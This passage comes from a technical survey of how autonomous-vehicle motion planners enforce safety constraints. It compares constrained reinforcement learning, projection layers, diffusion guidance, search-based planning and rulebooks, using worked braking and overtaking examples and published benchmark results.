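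A penalty lowers the average violation over the training scenes, but it sets no limit even on that average because other goals can outweigh it, as they can any soft cost. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that earns a reward of 90 at a safety cost of 12 with one that earns 70 at a cost of 5. The first policy scores higher with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, but the second scores higher if the penalty is 3.

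In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained planners to cross a simulated junction without traffic lights. The reward included 50 points for reaching the destination and minus 50 for a collision. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, 21.1% of test runs still ended in a collision or another serious violation.

### A limit on average cost

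Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the hand-picked weight with an explicit limit. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total safety cost and $d$ is the limit. With a limit of 8, the textbook's first policy is inadmissible whatever its reward. The usual way to solve the problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty weight that changes during training:

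$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. The weight rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, so violations are penalized more heavily. It falls when the cost is below the limit, and training shifts back toward the reward.

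A planner can meet the limit exactly and still fail often in a rare situation, because the limit applies to an average over all trips. Suppose a company allows one violation in 10,000 trips and simulates a million trips, so it allows 100 violations. In 200 of these trips, a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The planner commits a violation in half of those 200 trips and in no others, so it meets the limit. Since $J_C - d$ is zero, the update does not change $\lambda$. If the company then moves to a city where officers direct traffic ten times as often, the same planner commits one violation in 1,000 trips.

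A planner can fail every time in a kind of scene that occurs in fewer than one trip in 10,000 without breaching the limit, and scenes that the simulator never produces do not count at all. A violation rate this low is also hard to measure during training. In a batch of 1,000 trips, a planner exactly at the limit would have no violations about 90% of the time, and $\lambda$ would fall after each such batch.

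One response is to learn a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, since a limit on cumulative cost does not guarantee safety in every state (*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). But a network has to learn $\lambda(s)$ from data with few examples of rare states. In the junction tests by Li and colleagues, a method with state-wise multipliers had violations in 13.6% of runs, compared with 12.4% for a method with a single multiplier, and its vehicle got stuck more often. The single-multiplier method's violation rate rose to 23.1% when the test changed from mixed routes to left turns through denser traffic.

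*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed weights with multipliers on a planner built from a vision-language model. The planner was tested on NAVSIM v2, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. NAVSIM v2 scores a four-second plan made from real camera images, then further plans made from synthetic images that show the scene from other positions, up to two metres to either side of the human driver's. The synthetic images test whether the planner can recover from drift.

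Girgis and colleagues set a target of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, for staying on the drivable area and for driving in the right direction. The table shows the results on the real scenes as percentages.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Right direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
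| Reward of zero after any violation | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 |

With equal weights, the planner got further along its route but left the road more often. Weights tuned by the researchers did better, though drivable-area compliance was still lower than with imitation alone. The harshest reward, which drops to zero after any serious violation, did not produce the safest planner. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information. If every trajectory the model tries breaks some rule, all of them score zero, and the scores don't show which came closest to being acceptable.

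The multipliers worked best of these methods but missed all three targets, the second by a wide margin. On the synthetic scenes, compliance fell to 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%. Part of that drop occurred because the scenes were harder, since drivable-area compliance also fell from 98.8% to 90.6% for a rule-based planner with exact object positions.

A multiplier also responds to violations only after they occur. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that the standard method had violation rates of 47% to 90% during training on three simulated car tasks. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training this way in traffic.

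### Correcting each output

An optimisation layer applies the constraint every time the network produces an output. If the network proposes controls $\hat{a}$, such as an acceleration and a steering angle, the layer returns the nearest controls that satisfy the constraint:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\hat{s})\,a \le b(\hat{s}).$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the system's estimate of its surroundings, and $G$ and $b$ turn that estimate into limits on the controls. The layer projects the proposal $\hat{a}$ onto the allowed set, so it does not change a proposal that already complies. Engineers can calculate how $a^*$ changes with $\hat{a}$, so they can train the network with the layer in place, and the network learns to make proposals that need little correction.

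The inequality holds for every output, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, provided that at least one allowed control exists. But it constrains the estimated state $\hat{s}$, which may differ from the true one. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 25 metres from a stationary queue. To stop in time, it must brake at $v^2/2d = 100/50 = 2$ metres per second squared. If the network outputs a constant speed, the layer substitutes the necessary braking. But if perception consistently places the queue 25 metres too far away, the layer applies only half that braking. The car then hits the queue at about 7 metres per second, even though it satisfied the constraint at every step.

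The constraint itself can also be wrong. Li and colleagues tested a planner with a projection whose coefficients came from a second network, trained to predict safety costs. The planner had violations in 22.5% of runs, compared with 21.1% for reinforcement learning without a projection. Results varied widely between training runs, so the small difference means little, but the projection brought no visible benefit. They blame the linear formula that the second network used to approximate danger.

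Geometry gives a more dependable constraint. Li and colleagues also tested a correction that uses the quantity $h = \lVert r \rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2$, where $r$ is the gap between the centres of two vehicles and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the separation they need. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \eta)\,h_t.$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, a margin of 0.5 can fall no lower than 0.4 in one step, so the margin can approach zero without becoming negative. The correction applied this kind of condition to the learned planner's output, on the assumption that other vehicles keep a constant velocity.

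With fixed margins, two versions of this correction left the car stuck in 86.2% and 82.4% of runs, and violations still occurred in 4.6% and 8.7%. Other drivers in the simulation do change speed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no control within the vehicle's physical limits can satisfy the condition.

Their own system relaxes the condition when five networks agree about the likely outcome and tightens it when they disagree. It completed 92.3% of runs, with violations in 4.5%. In a demonstration with three crashed cars blocking the junction, the networks disagreed more and the vehicle drove slowly around the cars. This is a considerable practical improvement, but the strictness of the constraint now depends on a learned estimate of confidence, and five networks trained on similar experience may all agree on a wrong answer.

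### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. This allows the engineers to intervene before the trajectory is complete. At each step they can push it towards lower values of a safety cost $C$:

$$\tau_{k-1} = \mu_\theta(\tau_k, o) - \alpha_k \nabla_\tau C(\tau_k) + \sigma_k z_k.$$

In this formula, $\tau_k$ is the partly formed trajectory, $o$ is the sensor input and $\mu_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the next, less noisy version. The gradient term, scaled by $\alpha_k$, moves the trajectory away from, say, a road edge, and $\sigma_k z_k$ is the random noise that many such models add at each step. Engineers can change $C$ without retraining the model.

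Guidance makes safe trajectories more likely but sets no bound on an individual sample or on the average. The network's next output may move the trajectory back towards the road edge. When a trajectory passes between two obstacles, the pushes away from each can cancel out. If engineers increase $\alpha_k$ to overcome this, they may push the trajectory into shapes the network never learned to refine. Like a projection, guidance depends on estimated road edges and forecasts.

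### DriveSafer and the failures that remain

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines training penalties with a safety step at run time. It builds on DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner that takes camera and laser-scanner data. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy versions of a few typical trajectories, so it needs only two steps to refine them.

During training, DriveSafer adds three penalties to DiffusionDrive's own loss. They cover planned points outside the drivable area, points too close to other road users, and abrupt changes in acceleration. The collision penalty for one scene is

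$$L_{\text{Col}} = \frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} \max(0,\ d_{\text{col}} - d_{t,n}),$$

where $d_{t,n}$ is the distance to road user $n$ at step $t$ and $d_{\text{col}}$ is the minimum distance that avoids a penalty. Training then averages this over the scenes in each batch. In a plan with eight points and ten other road users, a single point that comes one metre too close adds only 1/80 of a metre to the scene's penalty, before weighting.

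The run-time step, which Sural and Rajkumar call safety guidance, takes the model's top-ranked trajectory and generates alternatives by varying the heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second and third choices, scores all the candidates against the map and the forecast positions of other road users, and selects the safest. Unlike the formula for steering a diffusion model, it does not use gradients. It is close to a separate check on a finished plan, except that it has to return one of the candidates, even if they all leave the road.

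Sural and Rajkumar tested the planner on the first version of NAVSIM. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the benchmark follows each four-second plan to the end without consulting the planner again. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is zero after an at-fault collision with another road user and one half after hitting a static object. DAC is zero if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. The remaining terms measure progress, time to collision and comfort. The benchmark leaves out moments in which keeping the same speed and heading would score above 0.8, and moments in which the human driver scored below 0.8. In the remaining moments, keeping the same speed and heading scores about 22 out of 100 on average.

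DriveSafer's average score was 90.3, up from DiffusionDrive's 88.1. Sural and Rajkumar focus on catastrophic failures, meaning plans that score zero. These fell by 48%, from 653 to 340 in 12,146 test scenes. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell by over 65%, from 448 to 154.

Excluding off-road failures, DiffusionDrive had 205 zero scores and DriveSafer had 186, a reduction of only 9%. The average collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from keeping the vehicle on the road. DriveSafer also has the best information for this requirement, because it uses a map at run time and assumes that the vehicle's position is known to better than a lane's width, whereas avoiding a collision requires forecasting what other people will do. The paper doesn't report separate results for the training penalties and the run-time step, so it is unclear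 how much each contributed.

DriveSafer still fails catastrophically in 2.8% of the test scenes. This isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the benchmark selects difficult moments and a planner on the road could revise its plan within the four seconds. The test is also weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the training and test scenes come from the same collection of recordings.

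Other planners have higher average scores. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reported up to 94.6 in January, and *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reached 92.6 in October. A high average can include zero scores, so these results do not show which planner has the fewest catastrophic failures.

### Learning the constraint from human drivers

The methods described so far require someone to write the constraint down, which is difficult for requirements such as leaving a cyclist enough room. An alternative is to infer constraints from recorded driving. If drivers want to arrive quickly but consistently decline a faster option, a constraint may rule it out. Some of these methods require the drivers' goals as an input, while others try to estimate the goals as well.

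Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, built such a constraint into an imitation planner. The planner generates $N$ candidate trajectories and chooses among them with probability

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{c(\tau_i)\,e^{r(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} c(\tau_k)\,e^{r(\tau_k)}}.$$

The reward $r$ measures how closely a trajectory resembles human driving. The constraint value $c$ ranges from 0 for a violation to 1 for acceptable driving. The constraint is soft, so a high reward can outweigh a low constraint value. A trajectory with $c = 0.1$ and $r = 3$ gets a weight of about 2, more than the 0.9 given to one with $c = 0.9$ and $r = 0$.

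On recordings of junctions, adding a collision constraint reduced collisions in closed-loop tests from 29.6% to 22.9% of scenarios. In traffic jams, combining constraints on collisions, leaving the mapped road and getting stuck reduced them from 36.9% to 27.1%. These rates are still high. The constraints also came only partly from human behaviour. The researchers labelled the candidate closest to the human trajectory 1, but they labelled a candidate 0 if it collided, left the mapped road or stayed stuck without good reason, so the network learned to recognise violations that people had already defined.

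Without such labels, the formula can't separate rules from preferences. Replacing $c$ with any other positive constraint value $c'$ and $r$ with $r + \ln(c/c')$ leaves the product $c\,e^r$ unchanged for every trajectory, so every probability also stays the same. A model in which crossing a solid line is nearly forbidden can therefore match the recordings exactly as well as one in which it is merely unpopular.

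More recordings of the same kind do not resolve this. Drivers may stay out of an empty bus lane because the law requires it, or because their own lane was moving just as fast. They would behave differently under the two explanations only when the ordinary lane is blocked, which may never happen in the recordings. Habits can also conflict with rules. If most drivers slightly exceed the limit on a road, a method that infers constraints from behaviour will learn the higher speed.

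Even a recorded violation may not be a driving error. NAVSIM v2 ignores a planner's violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. Cao and colleagues introduced this exception partly because map and object labels contain errors, and partly because drivers sometimes break a rule for good reason, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But the exception also applies when a planner repeats a human driver's mistake, because the recording doesn't show whether the driver's action was justified.

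## How does search-based planning enforce explicit constraints?

In search-based planning, engineers write down a rule, such as not crossing a solid line, and the planner searches for a trajectory that meets it. Nobody has to infer from recordings whether drivers avoid crossing the line because of a rule or out of habit. How strictly the planner enforces the rule depends on where in the search the rule is applied and on which trajectories the search considers.

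For example, an ego vehicle might be driving at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h, towards a car that has stopped 30 metres ahead, with a solid centre line separating its lane from oncoming traffic. It can stop in time by braking at $v^2/2d = 144/60 = 2.4$ m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 1.8 metres wide and centred in it, the ego vehicle must move 2.3 metres to the left to pass with half a metre to spare. This would put its left side about 1.45 metres over the solid line, which is illegal.

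### Finding a path

The algorithm A* finds the cheapest route through a grid. In Look's version the cells are half a metre wide, and the planner blocks every cell that lies off the drivable area or within half the ego vehicle's width of a static obstacle. The search repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching cell $n$ and $h(n)$ estimates the remaining cost to the goal. If $h$ never overestimates, A* returns the cheapest path on the grid.

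In search-based planning, engineers can enforce a constraint by blocking cells in the grid that the planner searches. The centre of the ego vehicle must be at least 1.8 metres from the centre of the lane to clear the stopped car, but within 0.85 metres of it to stay inside the line. If engineers block the cells that would put the vehicle over the line, no route past the car remains, so A* runs out of cells to search and returns no path. A* returns this result only when the grid has no path, but a street can have a path that the grid misses, because a gap that leaves the vehicle's centre 30 centimetres of room can fall between grid points half a metre apart.

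A path on a grid can have corners too sharp for a car to drive. Hybrid A* searches over headings as well as positions, joins them with short arcs of limited curvature, and tests the vehicle's full outline against obstacles. The resulting path is drivable, but the search is no longer guaranteed to find a path whenever one exists. To keep the search small, hybrid A* usually keeps only one partial path for each cell of position and heading, and it may discard the one that would have fitted between the obstacles.

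RRT* plans without a grid. It picks a random point, extends a tree of paths towards it, and keeps the new segment only if it is free of collisions. It then reconnects nearby points through the new one if that gives them a lower-cost path. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that as the number of samples grows, the probability of finding an existing path approaches one and the path's cost approaches the optimum. They left systems with restricted motion, such as a car with its turning circle, to further work. Their result is of limited use to a planner with only a tenth of a second to take samples. RRT* also cannot establish that no path exists, so in the example, with the line as a hard constraint, it would keep sampling until its time ran out.

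Look's path methods account for only some stationary objects. They ignore a stopped vehicle that is centred in the ego vehicle's lane and aligned with it, because it may only be waiting in traffic. The car in the example fits that description, so the path may run straight through it, and the next stage has to prevent the crash.

### Adding time to the path

A Frenet lattice describes motion by the distance $s$ along the road and the offset $d$ to the side. Look's version, which discards colliding candidates and picks the cheapest of the rest, draws each candidate as a polynomial. For a vehicle that moves sideways by $D$ in time $T$ and is parallel to the road at both ends, the standard fifth-degree polynomial is

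$$d(t) = D\,(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5), \qquad \tau = t/T.$$

Its peak sideways acceleration is about $5.8\,D/T^2$. At 12 m/s the ego vehicle reaches the stopped car in 2.5 seconds, so moving 2.3 metres sideways in that time requires a peak acceleration of about 2.1 m/s², slightly less than the deceleration needed to stop.

The planner uses constraints to reject candidates, and it can only choose from the candidates it generated. If the ego vehicle approaches at 25 m/s instead, with the car still 30 metres ahead, it has 1.2 seconds, and the polynomial requires 9.2 m/s², more than the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres can supply on a dry road. Steering hard one way and then hard back covers the same 2.3 metres at $4D/T^2$, or 6.4 m/s². A lattice limited to the smooth polynomial would therefore reject every swerve, even though the vehicle could physically make one.

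A planner that searches a distance-time graph keeps the path fixed and chooses only how far along it the ego vehicle should be at each moment. For every road user, it blocks the combinations of distance and time that would bring the ego vehicle too close to that road user's forecast position. It then searches the remaining combinations for the speed profile that is best under its objective function. If the path stays in the lane, the stopped car blocks all distances beyond 30 metres at all times, so every remaining profile stops short of the car.

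A path around the car avoids that obstruction but may encounter another. Suppose the path uses the opposite lane from 20 to 45 metres ahead, and a car 4.5 metres long approaches at 12 m/s from 80 metres away. Without safety margins, the ego vehicle must either pass the 45-metre point within 2.9 seconds or stay short of the 20-metre point for about 5.4 seconds. The first option requires an average speed of 15.4 m/s. If the planner enforces a speed limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), only the second option is allowed.

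*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that alternates between planning the path and planning the speed. In one case, the ego vehicle and an oncoming vehicle would meet 40 metres ahead. The planner shifts the path sideways at that point and slows down, which moves the meeting point to 30 metres, so it revises the path and then the speed again. Because it handles path and speed separately, a planner with 100 candidate paths and 100 speed profiles evaluates 200 candidates rather than 10,000 combinations, though it may miss the best combination.

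Fan and colleagues call traffic regulations a "non-negotiable hard constraint", but their planner starts with costs. A coarse search over a grid assigns a very large cost to collisions and a high penalty to leaving the road. Its result settles whether to pass an obstacle on the left, yield or follow, and it marks out a corridor. A second step then smooths the motion inside this corridor, subject to inequalities such as

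$$S_l(t_i) \le S(t_i) \le S_u(t_i), \qquad S'(t_i) \le V_{\max}, \qquad -b_{\max} \le S''(t_i) \le a_{\max}.$$

Here $S(t_i)$ is the distance travelled by time $t_i$, $S_l$ and $S_u$ are the edges of the corridor, and the other bounds limit speed, braking and acceleration. For the stopped car, $S_u$ would be a little under 30 metres. The planner applies more than 600 constraints at about 100 points and solves the problem in 3 milliseconds on average.

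The smoothing problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A suitable solver can find the best motion in the corridor or establish that the corridor contains no feasible motion. This guarantee is stronger than any the coarse search offers, but it applies only to the corridor that search chose.

### Optimising the controls

Trajectory optimisation adjusts steering and acceleration directly. It predicts their effect with a model of the vehicle, often the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one:

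$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta, \qquad \dot{v} = a.$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the position, $\theta$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles, $\delta$ the steering angle and $a$ the acceleration. Engineers can use an inequality to require clearance from each obstacle at every step. Trajectories to the left and right of an obstacle both satisfy the inequality, but those in between collide, so a solver that improves a plan gradually cannot easily move from one side to the other. Look's optimiser therefore starts from several guesses, including copies of the path shifted to each side and a braking profile. A safe trajectory may still exist even if every guess fails.

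Many optimisers replace the inequality with a penalty, because penalties are easier to handle. Suppose a planner minimises the square of its braking rate plus $w x^2$, where $x$ is how far it overshoots the 30-metre mark. With $w = 1$, the plan with the lowest total ends about 19 centimetres inside the stopped car, because a small overshoot adds almost nothing to the total while gentler braking immediately lowers it. Raising $w$ to 10 cuts the overshoot to about 2 centimetres but does not eliminate it. A safety margin or a collision check on the finished plan can eliminate it. Look's optimiser has such a check and returns the collision-free solution with the lowest total.

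All of these methods also plan only a limited time ahead. Look's optimiser plans for 3 seconds, but stopping from 12 m/s at 2.4 m/s² takes 5 seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes at only 1.4 m/s², it travels 29.7 metres in 3 seconds, so the plan contains no collision but ends 30 centimetres from the car, with the vehicle still moving at 7.8 m/s. Frequent replanning would catch the problem earlier, but after 2 seconds of such gentle braking the vehicle would already need to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop in time. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring that the vehicle can still stop safely from the last state of the plan.

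### Searching over other people's actions

A tree search includes other road users' responses to the ego vehicle by branching on their actions as well as its own. A fixed forecast leaves out these responses, such as an oncoming driver slowing down to let the ego vehicle pull out. If the ego vehicle, the oncoming driver and a driver behind can each brake, hold their speed or accelerate, one step has 27 combinations and five steps have about 14 million. Planners therefore explore only part of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, simulates many random continuations and concentrates on the branches that turn out well.

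The planner can discard an action if any response to it leads to a collision, or it can assign collisions a penalty and average over the responses. Suppose the oncoming driver slows down 99 times in 100 and there is a collision the other time. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and passing now saves 20 points of delay, the average collision penalty is 10 points, so a planner that averages will pull out. A planner that requires safety in every branch will wait. Neither accounts for a response missing from the tree, such as the oncoming driver swerving across the line.

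### PDM-Closed from start to finish

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* introduced PDM-Closed, a planner for nuPlan. The planner first finds the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and uses their centreline as its path. It then forecasts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction for 8 seconds. It treats a red traffic light as a stationary obstacle.

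Its candidate trajectories come from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead:

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The vehicle accelerates towards its target speed $v_0$ unless the gap $s$ is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$, which grows with the speed $v$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$. Here $\delta$ is an exponent. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* uses $s_0 = 1$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1.5$ m/s², $b = 3$ m/s² and $\delta = 10$.

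In the example, the speed and the closing speed are both 12 m/s, so the desired gap is $1 + 18 + 33.9 = 52.9$ metres, far more than the actual 30. With a target speed of 15 m/s, the formula gives

$$\dot{v} = 1.5\,(1 - 0.11 - 3.11) \approx -3.3 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The vehicle initially brakes harder than the necessary 2.4 m/s² and can ease off later.

PDM-Closed uses five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, because a single target speed made the planner either too aggressive or too slow. It combines each speed with three paths, one on the centreline and one a metre to each side, which makes 15 proposals. It simulates each proposal for 4 seconds with a model of the vehicle and its controller, because a real vehicle does not follow a plan exactly. It scores the simulated motion with the same formula as NAVSIM, multiplied by another factor that penalises driving against the traffic.

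A proposal that would hit a vehicle scores zero, which works like a hard constraint as long as some other proposal scores above zero. If every proposal would hit something, they all score zero and the scores can't rank them. For such cases, a separate rule replaces the plan with emergency braking if PDM-Closed expects the best proposal to collide within 2 seconds. At a steady 12 m/s, that rule takes effect 24 metres from an obstacle, where stopping in time requires a deceleration of 3 m/s².

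PDM-Closed would stop behind the car and stay there, because none of its proposals moves more than a metre from the centreline and passing requires 2.3 metres. It would do the same if the line were broken and passing were legal, so an observer could wrongly conclude that it stopped to comply with the line, when it had no proposal for passing.

### Three ways to treat the solid line

A planner with a wider range of candidates has to weigh staying on its side of the line against other goals. The table shows the outcome when the opposite lane is empty, for the original approach at 12 m/s and a faster one at 25 m/s. At 25 m/s, stopping would require a deceleration of 10.4 m/s², so the vehicle can avoid the car only by swerving over the line.

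| Treatment of the line | At 12 m/s | At 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Stops and waits | No acceptable plan |
| Soft cost | Stops or passes, depending on the weights | Passes if a collision costs more |
| Ranked below collision but above progress | Stops and waits | Passes |
| Ranked below collision and progress | Passes | Passes |

If the planner treats the line as a hard constraint, it gives the right result at 12 m/s when the stopped car is about to move off. If the car has broken down, the ego vehicle waits behind it indefinitely. At 25 m/s, the constraint rules out the only manoeuvre that avoids a crash.

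A soft cost allows the vehicle to pass, but the weights are hard to set. Suppose the penalty is 30 points for crossing the line and 1 point for each second of delay. A planner that looks 8 seconds ahead never counts more than 8 points of delay, and it starts again from zero each time it replans, so the vehicle never passes, even after waiting more than 30 seconds. If the penalty for crossing is only 5 points, the vehicle may pull out at once to overtake a car that is waiting at a red light. Engineers can make the penalty for delay grow with the time already spent waiting, but this adds another quantity to tune.

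Ranking the rules removes the need to set an exchange rate between them. The planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. At 12 m/s, stopping and passing both avoid a collision, so ranking the line below collision does not settle the choice, which depends on whether the line ranks above progress. At 25 m/s, the planner makes the same choice under either ranking of the line and progress.

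### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of automated vehicles, turned this idea into a general method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules and their priorities. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the fast approach above, a vehicle has no time to stop before an obstacle, so it crosses a double solid line because avoiding a collision has higher priority than obeying the line.

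The method uses "no concept of infeasibility", so a planner can always compare the available outcomes, even if all of them are bad. It is therefore important to measure how severely each outcome violates a rule. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and a wall prevents it from swerving. Full braking at 8 m/s² would reduce its speed at impact to 12 m/s and its kinetic energy to 23% of the original. A rule that records only whether a collision occurs would treat this impact the same as one at 25 m/s. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a planner reduces harm when it can't avoid a collision.

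Engineers do not have to rank every pair of rules. For example, a vehicle can squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. If neither lane keeping nor clearance has priority, the rulebook permits both manoeuvres. Developers can add priorities later until the rulebook settles every choice, for instance to adapt a common rulebook to one country's law. Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities, or a new rule below all the others, preserves existing strict preferences. A new rule placed higher could overturn them.

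Ranking rules makes value judgements easy to see but also absolute. Censi and colleagues describe a vehicle that must either hit an object in its own lane or cross the line and hit an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, so the vehicle hits the object. If it applied the same order strictly, it would accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set such priorities.

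### When no candidate meets every constraint

When an ordinary constrained search finds no trajectory that satisfies every constraint, it returns no plan, even though the vehicle is still moving. According to Fan and colleagues, strict rules make this more likely, because the chance that such a trajectory exists falls as the number of obstacles grows and as the planner fixes more decisions in advance. They call this a conflict between safety and "passability".

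Minimum-violation planning looks for the trajectory that breaks the rules least. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, studied goals that a vehicle can reach only by breaking a rule such as "always travel in right lane". Their algorithm grows a graph of possible motions by random sampling, as RRT* does, and tracks the violations along each. They proved that its solutions converge to the least-violating one as the graph grows, and ran it on an automated vehicle.

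Another approach keeps the constraints hard and drops them one group at a time, starting with the least important. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this to a street with two parked vehicles, two pedestrians and a moving car in the next lane. Once the planner relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, a minimum speed, it found a trajectory that met all the other rules.

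Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider a broken-down car that blocks the lane. They rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, so the best trajectory passes the car and returns to the lane. To rank returning above staying out of the lane, the planner has to measure how long a violation lasts as well as how far the vehicle strays. Otherwise, two trajectories that cross the line by the same distance would tie, even if one never returned.

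Strict ranking has a practical flaw, because a negligible difference in an important rule can override a large one in a lesser rule. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first wins by a thousandth, although it does far worse on the second rule. They therefore sort violations into levels. In their example, collision has levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane keeping 0 to 3. They then pack the levels into a single number, which for these ranges can be

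$$32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}.$$

Passing and returning has levels (0, 1, 1) and scores 5. A trajectory that stays in the lane without a collision but makes little progress has levels (0, 5, 0) and scores 20. Together, the two lower rules can add at most 27 points, so they can never outweigh a collision. The weights follow from the levels without tuning, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise the score.

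Coarse levels can make the planner ignore important differences. With only two levels for collision, it would treat impacts at 12 and 25 m/s as equal and choose between them on progress, which could favour braking less. Engineers who expect to use the ranking in unavoidable crashes need finer levels for the top rule.

Halder and colleagues use minimum-violation planning only after other methods have failed. The system first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule and may then try to repair one that does not. If both attempts fail, it computes the least-violating trajectory and asks a remote safety operator or an automatic verifier to approve it. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe trajectory that at least avoids a collision. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle would reach the car 30 metres ahead in 1.2 seconds, so a person could not realistically approve the swerve in time.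 Remote approval suits a vehicle that has already stopped behind a broken-down car.

### Why explicit constraints should carry over to new situations

If the stopped car in the example were an overturned lorry or a grand piano, also stationary and 30 metres away, the vehicle would still need 2.4 m/s² to stop. A* would block the cells around the object in the same way, and the object would still block the distance-time graph at 30 metres. A collision test needs the object's position, size and predicted movement, so the object need not resemble anything in earlier recordings. This is the main reason to expect this kind of planner to cope with unfamiliar scenes.

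*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* found that the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, then more than twenty years old, drove better than the learned planners tested in closed loop on the nuPlan benchmark. This contradicts the common claim that rule-based planners generalise poorly. However, the test scenes came from the same collection as the training data, and nuPlan supplies perfect object positions. The finding shows that a few rules can cover much ordinary traffic, but not that they can cope with a strange object.

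Look offers a closer test, because his planners worked from UniAD's camera-based perception. He tuned them on one dataset, then ran them in HUGSIM without changing any settings. In one scene, UniAD's learned planner drives into a stationary car 20 metres ahead, while a planner that combines hybrid A* with trajectory optimisation passes it on the left. Both planners had the same detections, so the different outcomes came from how they used them.

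Other constraints may be harder to apply in unfamiliar situations than the collision test. To respect a solid line, a planner must determine that the line is solid and still valid, which may be unclear where roadworks have added temporary markings. Whether to pass the stopped car also depends partly on whether it has broken down or is waiting in a queue, and its position and speed may be identical in both cases.

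## What can be proved about a plan, and from which assumptions?

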